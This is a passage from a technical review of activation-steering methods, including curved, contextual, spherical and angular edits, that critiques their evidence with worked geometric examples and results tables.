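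The ratio reflects scale as well as curvature, because its numerator measures distance between activations while its denominator measures distance between codes. If the decoder doubles every code, f(z) = 2z, the space is flat but the ratio is 2. If the decoder stretches one axis more than another, the space can still be flat, but the ratio varies with direction. Training pushes the codes towards a standard spread, so the ratio also partly reflects how widely the activations scatter. Dividing instead by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would correct this. Any flat concept would then give a ratio of 1, and Monday to Thursday in the idealised week would give 2.69/1.95, or 1.38.

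A test on synthetic data has a similar problem. Raval and colleagues placed two classes on a sphere of radius 10/κ and embedded it in 512 dimensions. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Curveball and linear steering performed about equally at low curvature. When κ exceeded 10, Curveball steering stayed about three times closer to the training points than linear steering did. It also matched or beat linear steering at reaching the target class in 72.9% of the combinations of curvature and strength.

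But raising κ from 0.1 to 20 also makes the sphere 200 times smaller, so a push of the same length becomes 200 times longer relative to the data. Such a push would overshoot small flat clusters too. The weighted average can't overshoot this way because it never leaves the region of the training points, and the main measure of success was the distance to those points. The test would be more informative if the two edits moved the activations equally far and the data stayed the same size as the curvature changed.

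### Gains and losses in two small models

Raval and colleagues compared Curveball steering with a difference of means in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, a Microsoft model with just under 4 billion parameters. For the four behaviours, each score is the largest increase in the probability that the model chooses the answer matching the behaviour in a two-option question. For the four tones, each score is the increase in a language model's rating of the text on a 100-point scale.

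| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

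Curveball steering wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, loses five and ties one. It wins seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions. On open-ended text it wins three and loses four, and for rudeness in Llama it falls nearly 60 points behind. Its largest gain is for corrigibility in Phi, but it has a small loss for the same concept in Llama. If the gains come from the concept's shape, that shape must differ greatly between the two models.

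In Phi, the linear edit changed the two-option answers by at most 2.9 points. It may be that no straight direction works, but the strengths tested may also have been too low or the layer unsuitable for that vector. Reporting each method at its best strength makes the comparison fairer, as long as the range tested was wide enough. Plotting each method's effect against how far it moves the activation would help settle the question.

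Raval and colleagues also propose a way to predict when the method will help. For each concept in Llama, they correlated the size of the Curveball edit with the distance from the activation to its paired example of the behaviour. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three concepts on which Curveball steering won clearly. It was at most 0.14 for the other five, including −0.42 for corrigibility. Curveball steering lost on four of these and won narrowly on sadness. The pattern is promising, but it comes from eight concepts in one model, and Raval and colleagues noticed it after seeing the results.

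They explain the gains by arguing that different regions of activation space need different steering vectors. They grouped the activations without the behaviour into clusters, computed a steering vector from each cluster to the paired examples with the behaviour, and found that these vectors differed from the overall one. But clustering noisy points can produce such differences on its own. Suppose the activations without the behaviour scatter around (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the paired activations average (5, 0) in both cases. The two cluster vectors are then (5, −1) and (5, 1), which point 23 degrees apart. But if the scatter is noise unrelated to the behaviour, (5, 0) is the right vector for every prompt.

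### A learned curve with one coordinate

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes KANSteer, a method that is given the order of a concept's values but learns their spacing and the shape of the curve. The researchers tested it on FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models, so the results are not direct evidence about language models. For each of ten concepts, they wrote prompts for five ordered values, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They generated all five images from the same initial noise, which kept the rest of the picture similar, and recorded activations at one layer.

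An encoder e gives each activation x a single number z, its position on the curve, and a decoder γ turns that number into a point in activation space. Both are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which build their outputs from learned functions of one variable. Training makes γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) match the measured difference x_j − x_i for every pair of values, and penalises positions that are out of order. The edit is then

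x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

Three curves show how the edit depends on the starting position:

| Curve | Edit from z = 1 with α = 1 | Edit from z = 2 with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| γ(z) = c + zw | w | w |
| γ(z) = (z, z²) | (1, 3) | (1, 5) |
| γ(z) = z²w | 3w | 5w |

The first curve is straight and gives the same fixed vector as ordinary steering. The second curve bends, so the direction of the edit depends on the starting point. The third is also straight, but the coordinate moves along it at a changing speed, so only the length of the edit varies. An edit that depends on the starting point therefore doesn't by itself show that a concept is curved.

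The learned curve beat a fitted line on every average score in all three FLUX.1 configurations. In the fastest configuration, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images is from those produced by ordinary prompts, was 28.6 for the curve and 47.9 for the line. In activation space, the curve left 47% of the variation unexplained and the line left 62%. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each method and value, so neither method had the unfair advantage of a better-tuned strength.

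They also argue that larger changes don't explain KANSteer's advantage, because its images differed less from the originals on average. But in the fastest configuration, KANSteer changed the season images more at every step. For the last three stages from caterpillar to butterfly, KANSteer changed the image more than three times as much as the linear edit, which hardly altered it.

The researchers measured the bend without steering, by how far the intermediate values lie from the line between the first and last. This perpendicular distance was more than 0.4 times the distance from the first value for every concept, and usually more than 0.7 times. This is good evidence that the values don't lie on one line, but it doesn't show that they lie on a smooth curve. If the five values were corners of a regular simplex, the ratio would be 0.87 for each intermediate value. Words like "chrysalis" and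 "butterfly" may well act as separate categories.

The learned curves were mostly straight. The best-fitting straight line accounted for 75% of the variance along the curve for hair curliness and 86% for facial expression, two of the more curved concepts.

In another test, the researchers fitted both methods to the first three values and steered towards all five. KANSteer again did better, with a Fréchet inception distance of 61.7 against 89.1. They conclude that the curve captures a continuous structure. But beyond the fitted range, every coordinate of the decoder is a constant times the same function of z, so the path there is a straight line. KANSteer may have extended the path in a better direction, but it can't have succeeded because the path kept curving.

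### Edits that depend on context without a curve

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes no assumption about the concept's shape. The method adds a small trained update to four weight matrices in each attention layer, the part of a transformer that mixes information between positions. This changes the model's weights instead of editing its activations, but the effect on the activations depends on the text. Changing the weights that compare two tokens alters how much one token takes information from the other, by an amount that depends on both. Jafari and colleagues train the update once on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts, then apply it to concepts outside the training set.

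On AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow an instruction while expressing a concept, MetaSteer scored higher than prompting in all six models tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the combined score was 1.32 out of 2 with prompting and 1.55 with MetaSteer. On a personality benchmark, the differences were small, with some favoring MetaSteer and others favoring prompting.

To see how linear MetaSteer's learned edits are, Jafari and colleagues averaged its change to the activation over many prompts for each of 150 concepts, then computed the cosine between that average and the concept's difference of means. The match was closer for changes of language or output format than for discourse structure or ways of framing an argument. They suggest that a single direction is enough for a change that affects the whole response in the same way, but not for one that depends on context. The groups don't fully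 fit this explanation, because the discourse and argument groups also include "written in lowercase" and "exactly two sentences".

A low cosine means only that MetaSteer and the difference of means disagree. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that another fixed direction might still work. If MetaSteer moved every prompt by (0, 1) and the difference of means were (1, 0), the cosine would be 0 even though both edits are fixed vectors. A high cosine doesn't show that MetaSteer makes the same edit to every prompt. If it moved half the prompts by (1, 1) and half by (1, −1), the average edit would be (1, 0), matching the difference of means, even though each edit was 45 degrees away from it. Determining how much the edits depend on context would require measuring how much they vary between prompts.

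### Why a better score doesn't establish a curve

Suppose a concept lies along a straight line, with some prompts starting at −1, others at −3, and the target at 1. The first group needs a steering vector of length 2 and the second needs one of length 4, so a fixed vector of length 3 misses the target by 1 for both. An edit that measures each prompt's starting position and adds the difference reaches the target every time, without following a curve.

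*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) presents an edit of this kind,

h′ = h + (c·[h, 1])d,

where d is a fixed direction, [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended, and c is a learned vector that sets the strength. If d has length 1 and c is (−d, τ), the strength is τ − d·h, so the edit sets the activation's position along d to τ from any start. This would be a better baseline for curved methods than a constant strength. If a curved edit still won, the gain would have to come from more than a strength that varies with the activation.

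Showing that linear steering produces activations that don't occur naturally also doesn't help identify a concept's shape, because the proof by Mishra and colleagues covers even random vectors, which are unrelated to that shape.

Several controls could separate the effect of the shape from the effect of extra flexibility. The table shows which of these controls each of the three studies reports.

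| Control | Raval and colleagues | *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| same number of fitted parameters | none reported | none reported; same training data | none reported |
| same displacement of the activation | none reported; best strength for each method | none reported; compares changes to the image | none reported |
| shuffled concept labels | none reported | none reported | none reported; shuffles sentence order in a separate analysis |
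| straight version of the same method | no steering scores | a fitted line | none reported |

In FLUX.1, a fixed vector at the edited layer has 3,072 parameters, while KANSteer's published settings imply about 60,000 if the encoder and decoder have one layer each. For Curveball steering, Raval and colleagues also chose the kernel settings separately for each model and concept. They included a degree-1 kernel when comparing how well different kernels reconstruct activations, but their main results don't include steering with it. Comparing degree-1 steering with Curveball's curved steering would show how much of the gain comes from the 20 components and the inverse instead of the curve. For KANSteer, shuffling the order of the five values would show whether a flexible curve fits and steers just as well through an arbitrary sequence.

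The number sequences of Sarfati and colleagues give stronger evidence of a bend. At a mean of 500, the straight edit made the prediction too wide. A variable strength can't explain the extra width, because a different strength would have changed the mean. The centroid for 500 had both the right mean and the right spread, and reaching it requires a different direction.

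## Fixed-length rotation and other corrections to a single steering direction

Most people who steer a model have only one difference of means. Several methods keep that single direction and change how the activation moves towards it. The best known, fixed-length rotation, turns the whole activation towards the steering direction while keeping its distance from the origin constant. It is meant to limit the side effects of steering and makes no use of the concept's shape. It differs from rotating a weekday around its ring, which takes Monday to Tuesday in the plane of the ring and leaves every other dimension unchanged.

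### One strength, two effects

Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees and increases its length to 14.1. Adding the same vector to an activation of length 40 turns it by only 14 degrees and makes it 3% longer. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that activations tend to grow from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the running sum. A strength that works at one layer can therefore be far too weak or too strong at another.

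In general, if an activation of length r makes an angle θ with the unit direction s, adding αs gives

new length L = √(r² + 2αr cos θ + α²), new cosine = (r cos θ + α)/L.

The strength α controls both the activation's direction and its length, and at high strengths it mostly adds length. In the first example, raising α from 10 to 50 turns the activation by only another 34 degrees but makes it five times as long as it was before steering.

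Models such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 normalise the activation before each attention and MLP (feed-forward) block, dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplying each coordinate by a fixed learned number. The block therefore computes the same output from an activation h as from 2h. This can make length seem unimportant, and Vu and Nguyen take it as a reason to treat direction as what matters in an activation.

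But each block adds its output to the unnormalised activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, and one of length 14.1 by 19 degrees. Suppose an edit multiplies h by β, and the next block adds b. The sum βh + b points in the same direction as h + b/β, so the following block receives the same input as if b had been β times smaller. The same argument applies at every later block, and the final normalisation removes the overall factor. Making an activation 20% longer therefore has the same effect as shrinking everything that later layers add at that position to 83% of its size.

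### Turning at constant length

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the activation along the shortest path on the sphere of its own radius. The formula for such a path is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp. If u is the activation scaled to length 1, moving it a fraction t of the way to s gives

h′ = r[sin((1 − t)θ) u + sin(tθ) s]/sin θ.

If an activation of length 10 is perpendicular to s, rotating it with t = 1/2 gives it a component of 7.07 along s and 7.07 along its original direction. Adding a vector of length 10 along s produces the same direction, but with a component of 10 along each. Rotation keeps the length at 10 by reducing the original component by 29%. At t = 1, it removes that component entirely and leaves only the component along s.

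The same edit can aim for a chosen cosine γ with s:

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v),

where v is the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to s.

You and colleagues also use a gate so that only some activations are rotated. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), which applies the method to human values, the gate allows the rotation only when the activation aligns sufficiently more with −s, the opposite of s, than with s. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives the gate's score as the probability of alignment with −s minus that of alignment with s, under a two-way softmax. This difference equals −tanh(κ cos θ). With that paper's value of κ = 20, a cosine of just −0.1 gives a score of 0.96 out of 1, so the gate behaves almost like a switch. The paper includes no ungated rotation and warns that some of its comparisons mix the effect of the rotation with that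 of the gate. Whenever gated rotation beats ungated addition, the gate may likewise account for some of the difference.

Angular steering, the method of Vu and Nguyen, isn't quite slerp. It uses a fixed plane, which contains the steering direction and the main direction in which that vector varies from layer to layer. If p is the part of the activation in this plane, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning it, the edit is

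h′ = h − p + |p|(b₁ cos φ + b₂ sin φ).

The edit turns p to the angle φ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It matches slerp only when the activation lies in the plane. Otherwise, the length of p limits how closely the edit can align the activation with the steering direction. For example, if p has length 1 and the activation has length 10, no choice of φ can raise the activation's cosine with the steering direction above 0.1. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism.

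Vu and Nguyen also apply their edit to the normalised vector that enters each block, not to the residual stream. The edit changes what the block computes but doesn't directly change how much weight the block's output gets. The argument about later layers therefore applies to methods that rotate the residual stream.

### Is the concept in the angle?

Fixed-length methods are based on the assumptions that an activation's length carries no information about the concept and that preserving it keeps the generated text from degrading. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested these assumptions separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The concepts they tested were truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

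They trained three linear probes for each concept: one on the full activation, one on the activation scaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. The first two were about equally accurate, while the third was near chance. They conclude that the models represent these concepts mainly in the activation's angle.

The agreement between the first two probes is less surprising in models whose activations have similar lengths, because rescaling then changes little. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that lengths at a given layer cluster tightly, and treats the activations as points on a sphere. Aparin and Gaintseva measured lengths across ten collections of text and found that how tightly they cluster depends on the model. Lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but vary much more at most layers of Gemma. The two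 probes also agreed in Gemma, which is the stricter test because of this variation.

The direction of the whole activation can encode a concept even when the concept depends on a radius within some plane. Gupta and colleagues found that hedging between two days moves the activation towards the centre of the weekday ring. If most of the activation lies outside the plane of the ring, this movement changes the activation's direction but hardly changes its length.

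### What happens when length stays fixed

To separate the effects of angle and length on steering, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six edits. They used the same difference of means for all six and edited every token position at three-quarters of the model's depth.

| Method | Edit | Keeps the length | Gives every token the same cosine with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | h + αs | no | no |
| rescaled addition | h + αs, scaled back to length r | yes | no |
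| matched addition | h + αs, with α chosen for each token | no | yes |
| spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | yes | yes |
| fixed turn | turn each activation by the same angle | yes | no |
| scaled spherical steering | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | only if β = 1 | yes |

Matched addition and spherical steering give each activation the same direction and differ only in the activation's length. At high strengths, spherical steering raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) much more than matched addition did, and it also lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But it controlled the concept better, reaching the highest task scores even at a moderate cosine of 0.5.

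If an activation starts perpendicular to s, matched addition multiplies its length by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.05 at a cosine γ of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. Fixing the length removes this growth but shrinks the component perpendicular to s, which falls to 71% of its original size at a cosine of 0.7.

Aparin and Gaintseva then held the cosine fixed and changed only β. At a cosine of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while task scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all tested values of β. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best length may be greater.

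One proposed explanation is that length limits how much information an activation can hold, so a strong push towards one concept at fixed length leaves less room for everything else. Another possible explanation follows from the normalisation argument. Multiplying every coordinate by 1.2 doesn't change the proportion of the activation devoted to the concept, but it reduces the influence of later layers. If those layers respond badly to an unusual direction, giving their outputs less weight would help. Measuring those outputs directly could distinguish the two explanations.

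Length alone can't explain the results, though. Ordinary and rescaled addition also differ only in length, yet they behaved very similarly. The fixed turn and rescaled addition both preserve length, but the fixed turn produced much higher perplexity at high strengths. This may be because addition turns long activations less than short ones, while the fixed turn and spherical steering don't. The first token of a prompt, for instance, has a distinct distribution of lengths in Llama and Qwen. Leaving that token unedited would test whether editing it causes part of the increase in perplexity.

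The assumption behind strict length preservation is therefore only partly right. Length is a weak indicator of whether these concepts are present, but keeping it fixed can make strong steering worse. Aparin and Gaintseva recommend choosing the angle and the length separately. They tested one layer per model and give no rule for finding the best length in a new model.

### Why aligned vectors can have different effects

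Even at a suitable length, a single steering vector may work on some prompts and fail on others. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overlapping concepts. Their Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis still assumes that each concept is a straight direction, but no longer assumes that independent concepts are perpendicular.

For each prompt, Gao and colleagues define an axis that runs from the original activation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. The difference between these two activations combines contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis must cancel because the difference lies along the axis. An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many prompts, usually points partly off the axis of any particular prompt. They study this off-axis part in a plane perpendicular to the axis, and call the directions in that plane that favour the target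 concept "sensitive sectors".

The axis from the original activation to the target doesn't determine which way a steering vector should lean. Suppose the move along this axis is (10, 0), made up of (4, 3) from the target concept and (6, −3) from another concept. The steering vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) both have a cosine of 0.98 with the axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other one. If the contributions had been (4, −3) and (6, 3), the axis would be the same but the second vector would be the better choice.

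In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for this structure by optimising steering vectors for a single prompt, then measuring how well the model predicted the target text at different positions around the main axis. The better and worse sides stayed in roughly the same place along the axis. In one example, they steered the model's response to a request for crossword help towards C and C++ syntax. At some positions the model wrote an introduction to programming, and at others it still gave crossword tips.

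Finding that one side of the axis is better and the other worse is weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself. Near the axis, almost any smooth measure of performance improves in one direction and worsens in the opposite one, whether or not concepts overlap. It is more informative to check whether the same side stays better along the axis.

In a broader test, Gao and colleagues gradually removed the off-axis part of a difference-of-means vector. In Gemma-2B-IT, keeping more of this part made both the target concept and the breakdown of the text appear at lower steering strengths. Vectors with no off-axis part gave the most stable text.

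But the off-axis part also makes the vector longer. A vector with 3 units along the axis and 4 off it has length 5. Removing the off-axis part leaves a vector of length 3, which needs 1.67 times the strength to give an equally large push. Onset and breakdown might both occur at higher strengths simply because the vector is shorter. Comparing vectors of equal total length would show how much the off-axis direction itself contributes.

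Gao and colleagues also checked whether prompts with similar axes respond at similar strengths, and found a correlation of −0.034. This agrees with their claim that the axis can't predict the outcome for a single prompt, although curved concepts or noisy measurements could also produce a correlation near zero. The test also requires an activation from a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept. The axis is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for choosing an edit beforehand.

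### Making some directions more expensive to change

If concepts overlap, an edit could reach the same reading on the target direction while disturbing the others less. Nguyen and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. An edit δ changes the reading on another feature direction f by f·δ. Averaging the square of this change over features gives the collateral damage,

δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the average of ffᵀ.

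Since nobody has a complete list of features, the method replaces f with activations from 100,000 tokens of web text, each activation scaled to length 1. Σ is then the second-moment matrix of these activations, so the method penalizes changes more heavily in directions where the activations are often large.

For one linear target, the best edit has a simple formula. Let d be the steering direction and let the edited activation x satisfy d·x = a. Minimising (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) under this condition, with a Lagrange multiplier μ, requires

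2Σ(x − h) + μd = 0,

so x − h must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹d. Choosing the multiple that gives the required reading yields

x = h + (a − d·h) Σ⁻¹d/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Nguyen and colleagues also require x to have length 1, which adds a second multiplier λ. Their solution is x = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(Σh − μd/2), with λ found numerically. Setting λ = 0 removes the length condition and gives μ = 2(d·h − a)/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d). Substituting this μ into their solution gives the formula above. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the solution without the length condition reduces to adding a multiple of d to h, and the solution with it reduces to slerp.

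Without the length condition, every activation moves along the same direction, Σ⁻¹d, and only the distance depends on the prompt. The formula resembles a step of dual steering, but Σ is fixed, while the covariance matrix in dual steering changes along the way and can make the path curve.

A small example shows the effect of the weighting. Suppose activations average zero and have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and let d = (0.6, 0.8). Each edit below raises the reading on d by exactly 1. The last column divides each squared change by the variance along its axis, which measures how unusual the change is relative to the activations' usual variation.

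| Edit direction | Edit | Collateral damage, δᵀΣδ | Unusualness, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d (plain addition) | (0.60, 0.80) | 2.08 | 0.73 |
| Σ⁻¹d (least collateral damage) | (0.21, 1.10) | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Σd (least unusual) | (1.15, 0.38) | 5.47 | 0.48 |

The weighted edit does 34% less collateral damage than plain addition because it moves activations further along the axis on which they normally vary least. This also makes it the most unusual of the three edits by the second measure. Reducing disturbance to frequently used features is therefore a different aim from staying close to ordinary activations, and here the two conflict.

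As evidence for their measure of collateral damage, Nguyen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on six benchmarks fell as the measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they varied the steering strength, which affects both quantities, so the length of the edit alone might have predicted accuracy just as well.

Their comparison with slerp is more direct. Averaged over steering strengths, benchmark accuracy differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in each of four models, with each method ahead in two. The optimisation may have had little room to improve on slerp, because it starts at the slerp solution and takes only one step. If the constraints are ignored, that step removes 60% of the change along the most heavily penalised direction, but only 0.6% along a direction penalised a hundredth as heavily.

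Their implementation also multiplies the target cosine by the absolute value of the activation's current cosine with d. Since the original target lies between −1 and 1, the edit can shrink the cosine or flip its sign, but can't increase its magnitude. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about strong pushes towards a concept, where Aparin and Gaintseva saw the largest effects of length.

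### Constant length doesn't keep a weekday on its ring

None of these corrections lets a single steering direction move through the weekdays in order. Holding the activation's length constant keeps it on a sphere centred on the origin, but the ring of weekdays generally has a different centre. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and its centre lies 10 units from the origin, in a direction perpendicular to the plane of the ring. Every day's activation then has length √101. Slerp from Monday to Thursday keeps that length throughout, but it cuts across the ring instead of passing through Tuesday and Wednesday. Halfway along, the activation is only 0.23 from the centre of the ring, almost as close as on the straight path (0.22).

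Slerp would follow the ring only if the ring were centred on the origin and the activation had no component outside the ring's plane. Even then, rotating towards Thursday would end at Thursday from every starting day, so the same edit couldn't move each day forward by one.

Choosing the angle and length separately doesn't change the direction of this path. Without a length condition, the weighted edit follows a straight line, which can cross the ring at most twice. Adding the condition doesn't identify the day either, because the target is still a reading on one direction, and two days can have the same reading.

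Angular steering comes closest, because it rotates the activation within a fixed plane. If that plane contained the ring, and the edit measured angles around the ring's centre, it could move any day's activation a chosen number of steps around the ring. But finding the plane and the centre requires activations from several days, which a contrast between two sets of examples doesn't supply.
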